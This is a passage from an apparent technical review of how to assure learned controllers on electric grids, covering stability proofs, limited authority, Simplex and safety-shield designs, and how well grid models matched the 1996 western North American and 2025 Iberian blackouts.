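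Measurements of X taken on ordinary days, with all lines in service, don't show what X becomes after an unusual combination of outages. Engineers can calculate X for each arrangement they foresee, and a safety shield could take over when a measurement leaves the proven range. Both approaches rely on the model or the measurements being right about conditions that may never have occurred. As with a simulator, the chance that an assumption fails limits any claim about the real grid.

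### Delays, saturation and changing networks

A delay can break a proof even when X is exactly right. If the inverter acts on a measurement that is one step old, the equation becomes

e(t+1) = e(t) − kX e(t−1)

The error now shrinks only if kX is between 0 and 1, half the previous range. If the gain k is 1 divided by an accurate estimate of X, kX is about 1, and an error that starts steady at 0.05 goes to 0, −0.05, −0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.05, and keeps repeating this cycle. If the measurements are two steps old, the upper limit on kX falls to about 0.62. The frequency proof by Cui and colleagues also leaves out delay, although their simulations included the circuits that inverters use to measure frequency.

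Engineers can include a maximum delay in the proof and then check the actual delay with hardware tests. *Stability-constrained Learning*, a page from a laboratory at the University of California San Diego, describes running a controller of this type on a 13-bus grid simulated in real time. The delay measured in such a test must also be typical of an emergency, when communication links may be congested or down.

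Equipment saturates when it reaches its maximum output. If a voltage is 0.05 per unit too low and the inverter can raise it by at most 0.03, it stays 0.02 too low whatever the controller's gain. The theorem of Shi and colleagues assumes an unlimited response, so it cannot apply to disturbances that saturate the inverters, which are among the most dangerous. Cui and colleagues handled limits better by clipping the controller's output at the equipment's maximum. The clipped output is still increasing or flat, so their energy argument still works. But they still had to assume that the power-flow equations have a solution after the disturbance, and there may be none after a large enough loss of lines or generation.

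Changes in the network can also alter X. On a branching network, each bus's entry in X is proportional to the total reactance of the lines between it and the substation. If switching supplies a bus by a longer route with 20% more reactance, its entry rises by 20%, enough to make the high gain unstable. Network changes are less likely to invalidate the frequency theorem, since most line arrangements satisfy its conditions.

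New equipment can have the same effect as new lines. Suppose ten inverters connect at one bus, each with a gain of 1 divided by an accurate estimate of X. Each would remove the whole error in one step if it acted alone. Together they apply ten times the needed correction, and the factor becomes 1 − 10, or −9. Feng and colleagues avoid this by analysing all the controllers as one system, but a utility must then recheck the proof whenever someone connects another inverter.

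### Properties outside the specification

Johnson and Butler accepted that a correct proof gives no protection if the requirements are incomplete. The frequency theorem guarantees that the grid settles, but not that it settles at an acceptable frequency. If a large power station trips and the inverters reach their limits, a 60-hertz grid could settle at 58 hertz and still satisfy the theorem. By then, relays would probably have disconnected customers. The theorem also sets no limit on how far the frequency dips before it settles.

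The model behind the stability proof also contains no line ratings. According to Zhou and colleagues, the East China grid's existing frequency control divides each shortage among five provinces in fixed proportions, and often overloads the lines between them. A controller with a valid proof of frequency stability could also overload lines. If one of those lines then tripped, the controller would have caused another disturbance that it had to handle.

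Engineers can add line flows, voltage limits and the depth of the dip to the list of properties to prove. Each addition makes the proof harder, and some require a more detailed model. Engineers also have to think of a property before they can try to prove it. In the 1970s, they could have proved that the Pacific HVDC control damped the oscillation it was built to damp, but they would have had no reason to ask about the British Columbia oscillation that it destabilised.

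## The case for limiting authority to what the evidence supports

Engineers could not foresee the British Columbia oscillation, but they could have stated how far the control was able to vary the flow on the HVDC link. Supporters of limited authority build on this kind of knowledge. They argue that engineers can start with the evidence they have and grant only the powers it justifies. Under the other three answers, as supporters see it, engineers choose the controller's powers first and then ask whether the evidence is good enough.

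### Weighing failures by what they cost

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, define the risk from a type of failure as its rate multiplied by the severity of its worst consequences. A utility can compare that product with what the controller saves:

(upper limit on failures per year) × (worst loss per failure) < benefit per year

Suppose a controller has run for one year without a failure. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate is three a year, at 95% confidence. If its worst possible action costs 10,000 euros, its expected losses at that limit are at most 30,000 euros a year, so a utility that saves 50,000 a year by using it still saves money overall. With the same record, a controller able to cause a billion-euro blackout could have expected losses of three billion euros a year.

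The rule also limits the loss a utility should let a controller cause in one failure. After T years without a failure, the limit is BT/3, where B is the controller's annual benefit. For a benefit of 50,000 euros, that is about 17,000 euros after one year and 170,000 after ten. The limit would take 60,000 years to reach a billion euros. A controller with greater powers would presumably save more, but even one that saved 50 million euros a year would need sixty years without a failure to reach a billion.

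A device's rating or a battery's capacity can limit losses, and engineers can check these limits without watching the controller. If the limits are tight enough, they also don't need to know how often the controller fails. If a controller can act once a day and no action can cost more than 100 euros, it cannot lose more than 36,500 euros a year, even if every action is wrong. A utility can therefore justify letting a controller act for the first time, which it could not do under the operating-history view.

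### Limits on the actions

The simplest limit caps how far the controller can move a device. An inverter with too high a gain can produce growing voltage swings. Suppose its firmware caps its reactive power at an amount that engineers expect to move the voltage by 0.01 per unit. If the network is 20% more sensitive than they estimated, the inverter can move the voltage by 0.012 per unit. The controller is still faulty, but the swings stop growing once its reactive power reaches the cap. An error that would invalidate a stability proof only slightly increases the voltage change that the cap allows.

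Limiting how often the controller acts gives operators time to notice a bad sequence and take over, but it doesn't prevent a single harmful action. A utility could also allow only reversible actions. The controller might switch capacitors, which operators can switch back, while people or conventional relays keep control of load shedding and generator tripping. Whether an action is reversible depends partly on how soon operators can undo it. An operator can usually reclose a line the controller opened by mistake, but by then neighbouring lines may have overloaded and tripped.

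Engineers can also withdraw a controller's authority when the grid leaves the tested conditions. If the evidence covers loads between 60% and 140% of normal with one line out, software can return the controller to advisory mode when a second line trips. An operator or another controller must then run the grid. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a safety shield for reinforcement learning that works only inside a certified set of states. If the system leaves that set, the training run ends or resets, but a live grid has to keep running.

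### A trusted controller in reserve

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s and has three parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a verified backup controller, and a verified decision module that switches to the backup when it detects an imminent safety violation. The switch has to happen while the backup can still recover the system.

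Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, worked out when a solar inverter should switch from a learned controller to a backup. They tested this on a simulated microgrid, a small network that can run with or without the main grid. The learned controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to control voltage. The backup was a droop controller, a standard device that responds in proportion to a deviation. They calculated a barrier certificate for the droop controller, which is a function h(x) of the system's state x that is negative in every unsafe state. If h is positive when the droop controller takes over, it stays positive, so the system does not enter an unsafe state.

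Every 3.2 milliseconds, the decision module predicts the value of h one step ahead under the network's proposed action u. It switches to the droop controller if

ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0

where ĥ is the predicted value and λ is the largest error the approximation can make. The module also switches if the state is close enough to its operating limits to cross them within one step, because λ is valid only inside those limits. If neither condition holds, the droop controller will still be able to recover after the step.

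In the simplest configuration, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the droop controller. To test the switch, Damare and colleagues substituted a controller that kept raising the voltage. The module switched about three steps, or nine milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded its limit. They also searched 100,000 starting states for small changes to the inputs that would make the network fail, and found eight. All eight led to violations when the network ran alone, but none did with Simplex.

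The network needed no proof, and engineers can retrain it without repeating the proof for the droop controller. But that proof depends on equations that model the microgrid. Damare and colleagues compared the equations with a more detailed simulator, and the voltages differed by no more than 0.12% on average. This comparison was between two models, and the researchers left noise and other uncertainty to future work.

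Requiring a proof for the backup controller also limits which controllers can serve as backups. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks made while the system runs. In one case study, these checks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural-network controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

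### Checking each action

A safety shield intervenes less than Simplex does, because it leaves the learned controller in charge. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested one on Grid2Op, a simulator for comparing grid controllers. At each step, the controller could disconnect one line or do nothing. The shield simulated the proposed action one step ahead and replaced it with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98% of its limit.

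Malik compared ordinary reinforcement learning, with and without the shield, with a two-level design in which a learned policy chose broad changes to the grid's layout and a lower level carried them out. Malik trained the controllers on a 14-bus grid, then tested them on that grid with a line forced out of service and on a 118-bus grid without retraining. Episodes lasted up to 200 steps. The table gives averages. A peak loading of 1 means that the most heavily loaded line reached its limit.

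| Grid | Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus, forced outage | Ordinary | 50 | 1.21 | – |
| 14-bus, forced outage | Ordinary with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| 14-bus, forced outage | Two-level with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 118-bus | Ordinary | 200 | 0.88 | – |
| 118-bus | Ordinary with shield | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| 118-bus | Two-level | 200 | 0.98 | – |
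| 118-bus | Two-level with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After an outage, the shield tripled the survival time of the ordinary controller. The two-level controller did even better, but its shield blocked only one action every four episodes, so most of the improvement probably came from the policy. Malik reports no outage test of the two-level controller without a shield, which would have shown how much the shield contributed. On the larger grid, every controller lasted the full 200 steps, so those tests don't show that a shield improves survival.

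The outage results come from 20 episodes for each controller. Even if a controller succeeded in all 20, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 14%. The shield also made its predictions with the simulator's own model, so the tests couldn't show how it would perform on a grid that differed from the model. The preprint is unfinished and still contains a note about replacing the figures.

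### Combining the evidence

A utility that relies on such limits has to show that they work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats system design, testing and formal verification as complementary, because none of them alone can guarantee that a system will meet only the situations its designers anticipated. Engineers can combine them in a safety case. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra explain in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* that this is a document that makes claims about a system and supports them with arguments and evidence.

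For a voltage controller, the main claim might be that its failures cost less than 30,000 euros a year. Hardware tests could show that the firmware enforces the cap on each action, and a proof could cover the backup controller. Simulation could estimate how often the learned controller proposes harmful actions. Service records could show how often disturbances actually occur and be used to test the model's predictions.

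Littlewood and Rushby show how to combine two of these claims. They consider a complex system watched by a monitor simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never miss a dangerous failure. The rate of undetected failures is then at most

M + F × P

where F is the rate at which the complex system fails, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything they share, such as a sensor.

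Demands that are hard for one system are often hard for the other, so multiplying their failure probabilities would be a mistake. Multiplying by P avoids this problem because whether the monitor is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, and the formula assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every failure. However, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) note that an assessor's uncertainties about F and P may be linked.

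Suppose the learned controller orders a harmful action once in ten years, the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and a faulty shared measurement misleads both once in 1,000 years. F × P is then one in 10,000 years, and the total is 11 in 10,000 years. Shared measurements account for ten of those 11. Giving the monitor its own sensors could therefore remove most of the risk, while further proof work on the monitor would remove at most one-eleventh of it.

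Different kinds of evidence can all be wrong together if they rely on the same grid model. If simulation, a proof and a hardware test each have a 10% chance of being misleading, and their errors are independent, all three will mislead in only 1 in 1,000 cases. But if all three depend on one model of how motors stall, and that model has a 10% chance of being wrong, they will mislead together in 1 in 10 cases. Service records are especially valuable because they don't come from the model.

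Safety cases can also be wrong as a whole. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for High Dependability*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples, and argue that risk assessments should account for this doubt more explicitly. Under the expected-loss rule, even a small doubt can make up most of the expected loss. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument for the 10,000-euro cap is wrong and that each failure would cause a billion-euro blackout. With three failures a year, the expected annual loss would then be about 30 million euros instead of 30,000.

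### Extending authority in stages

Limits on authority need not be permanent. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose introducing a new system at a scale where the risk is acceptable, then using its record of safe operation to support wider use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) interprets aircraft certification in this way. Flight tests can't show that an airliner will be safe for its whole service life, but they may give enough confidence to fly a handful of aircraft for the first six months. Safe operation during that period then supports confidence in the next six months, with a larger fleet.

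A utility could similarly start with one substation and add others. But a good record carries over only partly to new conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for autonomous vehicles that have already completed 200 scenarios in a new setting without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence from 84% to about 90%, and more of them would add little. The new setting in that example has fewer adverse scenarios than the old one, whereas extending a grid controller's authority usually means harder conditions or more powerful actions. Years of successful capacitor switching are weak evidence that a controller can decide when to trip a generator.

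### When limits fail or cost too much

Shields, like simulations, depend on models. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that when a shield's model differs from the real system, the shield can correct actions in the wrong direction. It proposes learning the effect of each action instead, which makes the shield less sensitive to model errors but can carry over uncertainty from training. A fixed cap requires no predictions while the controller runs, but engineers still need a model to work out what the largest permitted action could do to the grid.

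Predicting only one step ahead may also be insufficient, because overloads can spread after a delay. Malik acknowledges this and suggests predicting several steps ahead. That would catch more harmful actions, but the prediction would have more time to diverge from the real grid.

Blocking an action can itself be unsafe. In Malik's outage tests, the ordinary controller with a shield still had an average peak line loading 14% above the limit, probably because the outage overloaded a line before the controller acted and doing nothing left it overloaded. Littlewood and Rushby began with the two protection systems at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, either of which can make the reactor safe by shutting it down. A grid has no equivalent safe state, because switching it off is the failure everyone is trying to prevent. A shield that wrongly blocks load shedding during a voltage collapse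 lets the collapse continue.

Simplex has a similar problem. Its guarantee holds only if the system starts in a state from which the backup controller can recover, and a severe fault may push the grid outside those states before either controller can respond.

Monitors must therefore avoid both missed failures and false alarms, and reducing one can increase the other. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. In a 1997 incident on an Airbus A300, by contrast, a monitor wrongly reported an electronics failure and triggered an automatic reset.

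Limits also reduce the benefit of a learned controller. In HADREC's simulated emergency, the controller helped by tripping a 300-megawatt generator, a large, fast action that is hard to reverse. A utility that allowed only small, reversible actions would prohibit it. Limits are easiest to accept in routine voltage control, where operators often have time to approve each action anyway. The case for limited closed-loop authority is probably strongest for devices such as inverters, which have to make small adjustments faster than any operator could approve them, although a grid may contain thousands of these devices.

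### When limited controllers interact

Ten inverters at one bus can overcorrect together even if each one's output is capped. If each can move the voltage by up to 0.01 per unit, together they can move it by 0.1 in either direction, far outside the normal range. The utility also has to limit their combined effect. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) addresses this by giving each controller a contract, which states what it guarantees and what it assumes about the others. The contracts together have to imply that the whole system is safe.

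RAND, a US research organisation, has simulated what happens as more of a grid's operators adopt AI. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, used a game with two kinds of player. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which manage demand for groups of customers, choose how much to consume. Each player has its own payoff, and everyone loses when production and consumption don't match. On each turn, the program randomly picks one player to revise its choice. The probability that the player chooses action a is proportional to

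exp(T u(a))

where u(a) is the payoff and T controls how strongly the player favours higher payoffs. Players therefore usually choose well but occasionally make a bad choice. In the main experiment, players with AI could choose from every possible action, while the others could choose only actions close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns each with one, three, six, ten and twelve AI adopters of each kind.

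With three adopters of each kind, total welfare rose quickly and stayed high. With six or more, a growing number of runs declined towards a much lower level. Tapia and colleagues attribute this to AI players occasionally making bad choices far from their previous ones, which the next players often couldn't offset. Restricting the AI players to actions close to their previous ones stopped the decline, but welfare settled at around −970,000 in the model's units. That was better than the low level of −4.5 million but worse than the figure of about −16,000 for three unrestricted adopters of each kind.

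This is evidence that AI operators can interact badly, but the problems arose among players with unrestricted choices. The result is therefore a stronger argument for limiting each controller than against it. In its plain-language account of the work, RAND recommends human oversight and test environments where companies can try AI before using it on the grid.

The working paper had not been formally peer reviewed, and Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published model they started from. Their game also leaves out overloaded lines and cascades, so it can't show whether many controllers, each within its own limits, could together cause a blackout.

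## Whether grid models hold in the conditions that cause blackouts

Unlike RAND's game, the simulators that utilities use represent power lines, generators and at least some relays. Supporters and critics of simulation mostly agree that these models work well in normal conditions. They disagree about whether the errors are concentrated in extreme conditions, where a safety claim for a learned controller relies most on simulated evidence.

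Critics suspect that grid models are inaccurate in the conditions that cause blackouts, because a relay that never operates in normal conditions can be missing from a model, or have the wrong setting, without anyone noticing. Supporters trust the physics in the models and add that engineers correct the errors each disturbance exposes. A blackout in 1996 tested both positions more thoroughly than most other events have.

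### August 1996

On 10 August 1996, the grid of western North America broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), all of the Bonneville Power Administration, reconstructed the outage in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*. The WSCC, or Western Systems Coordinating Council, was the region's reliability body. That afternoon the Pacific Northwest was importing power heavily from Canada and exporting heavily to California. The hydroelectric plants on the lower Columbia River, which normally support the voltage along that route, were producing little. Two 500-kilovolt lines were already out of service.

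At 15:42 a third 500-kilovolt line, carrying 1,300 megawatts, sagged close to a tree and flashed over. Its power moved to lines further east and to the lower-voltage network, where some lines reached 115% of their thermal ratings. About five minutes later, a relay failure disconnected one of these lower-voltage lines and another sagged into a tree. Thirteen generators at the McNary plant then began to trip one after another because the protection on their excitation systems malfunctioned. Power started to swing between north and south roughly once every four seconds.

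At first the swings stayed the same size. Automatic generation control, a central system that adjusts power stations to restore frequency and scheduled exchanges, then raised output on the upper Columbia, which put more load on lines already under stress. As voltages sank, converters on the Pacific HVDC link hit their limits in the low part of each swing. The link's power, which its controls normally hold constant, began to swing too. The swings grew until protection disconnected the lines to California, 75 seconds after the first McNary generator tripped.

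Kosterev and colleagues first simulated these events with WSCC's standard model, which combined data from the region's utilities. In the simulation, the swings died away. Voltages did not decay, the HVDC link carried steady power, and the frequency dipped only 60% as far as it did in reality.

The damping ratio ζ measures how quickly an oscillation shrinks. When ζ is small, each swing is about e^(−2πζ) times as large as the one before. Engineers at Powertech Labs calculated a ratio of 8.1% for the standard model, so each swing would be about 40% smaller than the last. In the recordings from just before the breakup, the ratio was −7.62%, so each swing was about 60% larger.

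Measurements from earlier that day suggest where the model went wrong. *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events* (Hauer and Dagle, 1999) lists a damping ratio of 8.4% at 10:52, during a test with Bonneville's braking resistor, and 3.5% after the line failed at 15:42. The standard model's figure for the breakup was close to the morning measurement. The model seems to have missed most of the drop in damping during the day, as critics of simulation would expect.

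### Matching the recordings afterwards

Kosterev and colleagues needed five sets of changes before the simulation matched the recordings.

| Part of the grid | Standard model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific HVDC link | Two terminals with simplified controls | Four terminals with detailed controls |
| Automatic generation control | Left out | Acts at three hydroelectric plants |
| Large steam turbines | Respond at once when frequency falls | Do not respond |
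| Lower Columbia generators | Slow voltage controls and limiters left out | Both included, along with plants that held a fixed power factor |
| Loads in the Northwest and Canada | Draw constant current at any voltage | A mixture of motors and other loads |

The standard model let steam turbines produce more power immediately, although a boiler may need minutes to supply more steam. Removing that response made the simulated frequency dip agree closely with the recorded one. After the first four changes, the simulated grid was still more heavily damped than the real one, so Kosterev and colleagues changed the loads last. In the final version, the damping ratio just before the breakup was −6.35%.

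This shows that a grid simulator can reproduce a blackout. But Kosterev and colleagues knew what had happened and kept changing the model until it matched the event. They also gave the model the recorded sequence of events, including the loss of the McNary generators, so it did not have to predict that the generators' protection would malfunction.

In a discussion printed with the paper, Morison, Yirga and Kundur of Powertech Labs report matching the same blackout with different changes. They reproduced the growing oscillations without representing motors. Instead, they made more of the load draw constant power regardless of voltage, which sharply reduced the damping. They concluded that the HVDC link and automatic generation control were not the fundamental cause, and that adjusting the stabilisers at three power plants in southern California would have prevented the instability.

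Kosterev and colleagues replied that this load model left out the air conditioners and irrigation pumps that customers were running on a hot Saturday. They also objected that Powertech had raised the minimum firing angle of the HVDC converters from 5 to 9 degrees to imitate the link's behaviour, with no physical basis. In their own simulations, extra capacitors in the Northwest would have prevented the blackout.

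The physical argument supports Kosterev and colleagues on the loads, but Hauer and Dagle consider the role of the HVDC link unresolved. Part of the evidence for its involvement came from small timing differences between recorded signals, and the recording system could delay one channel by up to half a second relative to another. In an oscillation at 0.23 hertz, half a second is 41 degrees of a cycle, close to the differences used in the analysis.

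Two models could fit the same blackout and still imply different causes and remedies. Depending on which model it was trained on, a controller might learn to rely on the HVDC link or to leave it alone. Hauer and Dagle warn that a model fitted to one disturbance will very probably match others less well. They recommend checking it against many disturbances, planned tests and the small fluctuations always present on a grid.

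### An early warning and a false alarm

Engineers had found some of these errors years before the blackout. In 1988 WSCC set up a working group on oscillations, and over the next six years the group compared the planning models with tests and disturbances. It found that the slow oscillation between Canada and California sometimes had much less damping than in the models. It warned that this could become important as imports from Canada increased, and those imports were high on the day of the blackout.

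From about 1985, simulations predicted severe oscillations at a higher frequency, 0.7 hertz, between northern California and Arizona, so utilities limited power transfers between Arizona and California. According to Hauer and Dagle, measurements later showed that this oscillation was usually better damped than in the models. Most engineers had therefore worried about the wrong oscillation, because the planning models overstated the risk from this one and understated the risk from another.

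Hauer had worked on the group's studies, so he had a stake in its warnings being right. However, Kosterev and colleagues accept that WSCC had approved the group's recommendations but had not carried them out.

This history weakens the critics' case in one respect, because ordinary tests and smaller disturbances exposed the model's most dangerous error without a blackout. It gives less reason to trust that utilities act on what they find. If a safety claim relies on a validated model, someone has to correct the model when a comparison fails, and withdraw the claim until the model is corrected.

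### Routine checks since 1996

Supporters of simulation can point to the region's later efforts to check its models. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (Silverstein, Kosterev and colleagues, 2014) describes how the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which took over WSCC's role, required performance tests of power plants and updates every five years. In 1999, Bonneville began using phasor measurement units to record how plants responded to real disturbances. By 2014 it had these instruments at 15 plants totaling more than 20,000 megawatts. WECC's engineers were also comparing the regional model with every major disturbance.

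In Bonneville's experience, these comparisons showed that 60% to 70% of the models plant owners supplied did not accurately predict how the plants behaved in real disturbances. The agreed view that models are good in normal conditions is therefore too generous, at least once something disturbs the grid. But when errors appear in ordinary disturbances, engineers can find and correct them without a blackout.

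Some corrected models then passed further tests. Bonneville built a model of the 1,100-megawatt Columbia nuclear plant from its response to four disturbances, then verified and recalibrated it using ten later ones. The later disturbances are better evidence because the model already existed when they happened, but recalibrating it along the way made the test less strict. At Grand Coulee in 2009, the generators responded to an oscillation differently from their model. Engineers suspected a failed power system stabiliser, and the plant's operator confirmed it. The model was right about how the plant should have behaved, so the mismatch revealed the fault. But a simulation of the whole grid using that model would still have been wrong until someone noticed the failure.

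Checking one plant is also easier than checking a grid, because engineers usually feed measured voltage and frequency into the plant's model. If the model produces too much reactive power at one moment, the next measured voltage is still correct, so the error cannot spread. In a simulation of the whole grid, the extra reactive power would raise the voltage at neighbouring plants, which would then respond. Accurate plant models are necessary for an accurate grid model, but they don't guarantee one.

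Arizona lost 1,700 megawatts of generation on 4 July 2012. In WECC's comparison, the regional model as it stood before the event did not closely predict either the frequency or the extra power on a major transmission path. The match improved after engineers recalibrated the governor data. The 1996 model had also been wrong about how generators respond to falling frequency, and WECC had issued a recommendation on governor models in the early 2000s after another mismatch. Sixteen years of corrections had improved the model but had not kept this part of it accurate.

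Silverstein and colleagues present this work as a success for phasor measurements, and the record largely supports them. They also noted in 2014 that few wind and solar plants had full phasor monitoring, and these types of plant were prominent in the next large blackout.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, published its final report on 20 March 2026. The report, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), describes the blackout as the first in continental Europe to involve rising voltages and a cascade of generator disconnections.

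In Spain, reactive power was a more urgent problem than the shortage of power that most blackout protection is designed to handle when generation is lost. Many generators were holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage and made further disconnections more likely.

The rise began at 12:32, when large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. These plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that their reactive power stayed in constant proportion to their active power, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, work out the effect from

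ΔQ = ΔP tan(arccos pf)

where ΔP and ΔQ are the changes in active and reactive power and pf is the power factor. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of active power. A reduction of 500 megawatts therefore removes about 100 megavolt-amperes of absorption, at a time when the voltage is already rising.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the findings, gives the sequence of large trips:

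- 12:32:57: 355 megawatts of wind, photovoltaic and solar thermal generation near Granada.
- 12:33:16: 727 megawatts of photovoltaic and solar thermal generation near Badajoz.
- 12:33:17: 928 megawatts of wind and photovoltaic generation in five provinces.

Two seconds after the last of these, Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was not designed for a blackout caused by high voltage.

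A simulation that checked voltage only on the transmission network could miss such a cascade, as the Granada trip shows. The trip removed 165 megavolt-amperes of absorption, more than the whole 500-megawatt reduction had removed. Overvoltage protection on a transformer caused it, although the 400-kilovolt network was at 417.9 kilovolts, below the usual European limit of 420. Albustami and Taha note that these relays often measure voltage inside a plant or on the far side of a transformer, where it can be higher.

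The voltage margin was narrow even where relays followed the rules. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts in some conditions, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. The panel also found relays with thresholds below the required levels, and some that tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a spike pass.

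A hypothetical simulation of the Spanish grid with every relay at its required setting would have shown some of these plants staying connected longer than they did. ENTSO-E's summary of the causes lists weak voltage control, small margins, reactors that operators had to switch by hand, and the loss of reactive absorption, but not a faulty simulation model. The blackout is therefore not evidence that a validated model failed.

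The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) argues that the conditions were challenging but should not have been unexpected. The Spanish system operator had already identified the lack of voltage control from renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

### Missing data in the Spanish investigation

The panel had trouble finding out what some equipment had done. pv magazine reports that distribution companies had no production data for generators below 1 megawatt, most of them rooftop solar. Two inverter manufacturers volunteered aggregate figures, which showed small units disconnecting as the voltage rose. Several owners of larger plants said they had no fault records, and the panel could not determine what caused some disconnections.

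Even good recordings can leave a relay's trip threshold uncertain. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* describes one substation where instruments showed 435.4 kilovolts at the moment of a trip. That figure may already have included the effect of the trip, because of how phasor measurement units calculate and time-stamp their readings. An engineer who used it to infer the relay's threshold could therefore set the threshold too high in the model.

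Power Magazine reports that the panel's simulations found that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and that more inertia would not have kept the Iberian grid synchronized with the rest of Europe. Both results are for hypothetical versions of the grid, so nobody can check them against recordings of the event. Their reliability depends on how well the same model reproduces what actually happened, and neither ENTSO-E's briefing nor Power Magazine gives a figure for that. The inertia result seems safer, since it is only a finding that one change would not have been enough.

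The panel's recommendations suggest that the investigators found this work harder than it should have been. The panel asked for a standard procedure to save a common model of the European grid immediately after any major event, so that later simulations start from the right conditions. It also recommended checking generators' protection settings and investigating unexpected trips in normal operation.

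### What varying the parameters can cover

The benefit of varying a simulator's parameters depends on whether the model has a wrong parameter value, lacks a mechanism, or contains a device whose setting nobody knows.

Varying parameters works best when the model includes the component and only its parameter value is wrong, as with the governors in 2012. Engineers could base the range on past comparisons, for example on how far plant models had differed from recordings.

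The standard model of 1996 lacked automatic generation control, and as with the European busbar coupler, no choice of parameter values could make up for the omission. A wrong value can sometimes imitate what is missing, as Powertech's higher firing angle imitated the HVDC link's controls. The model then matches the recording, which gives engineers less reason to look for the omission, but the imitation may fail in a different disturbance.

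Every relay and inverter has definite settings, but the people running the simulation don't know some of them. They can try a range of values, provided that the model includes the device and the range includes settings that break the rules. They also have to consider that many devices may be wrong in the same way. If 100 plants each have a 10% chance of having a relay that trips too early, and engineers draw each setting independently, about ten plants trip early in a typical run, and more than 20 do so in fewer than one run in 1,000. If all 100 plants use the same manufacturer's default, there is a 10% chance that they all trip early, which is the case that matters most and one that independent draws would almost never produce.

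Bounds can be more useful than random draws here. Albustami and Taha calculate the voltage at each relay over the short time in which the relay could operate, using upper and lower limits wherever data are missing. For example, if a relay's threshold is somewhere between 430 and 440 kilovolts, a peak of 425 is safe, a peak of 445 that lasts long enough causes a trip, and a peak of 435 is inconclusive. Their method identifies plants whose data are too poor to support a conclusion. In tests on five grids, the largest with 2,000 buses, no plant classified as safe tripped within the time considered.

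Those tests compared the method with more detailed simulations, not with recordings. The 2,000-bus grid reproduces the mechanism of the Iberian blackout, but it is not a model of Spain and Portugal. The method also requires someone to include each relay. Simulations are likely to cover the last blackout better than the next one, because investigations reveal missing mechanisms that engineers can then add to their models. For example, once investigators know that small rooftop solar units disconnect at high voltage, engineers can model the units as a block and set bounds on its uncertain size and voltage threshold.

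### Predicting before the event

Matching a recording after a blackout cannot settle the dispute, because engineers can adjust a model until it fits. A stronger test is to score the predictions of a model saved before the disturbance. Nobody knows which line will fail next, but a utility can save its model and the state of the grid every day and lock both against changes. After a disturbance, engineers run the saved model with only the initial fault as an input, leaving out the generator trips that followed. In such a test, a model of the 1996 blackout would have had to produce the McNary trips itself.

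The utility should also decide in advance which events it will compare, such as every loss of more than 1,000 megawatts, so that it can't report only the comparisons that went well. It must count false alarms as well as missed dangers, because the warnings about the 0.7-hertz oscillation restricted power transfers for years.

Each prediction should be a range, for instance for the lowest voltage at a given bus. If the model gives a 95% range from l to u, a common scoring rule is

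score = (u − l) + 40 × (distance of the result outside the range)

and a lower score is better. Suppose the voltage actually falls to 0.93 per unit. A prediction of 0.94 to 0.96 scores 0.02 + 40 × 0.01, or 0.42. A vaguer prediction of 0.90 to 1.00 scores 0.10. If the voltage had fallen only to 0.95, the narrow range would have scored 0.02 and beaten the vague one. The rule therefore rewards precision, but only when the model is accurate enough to justify it.

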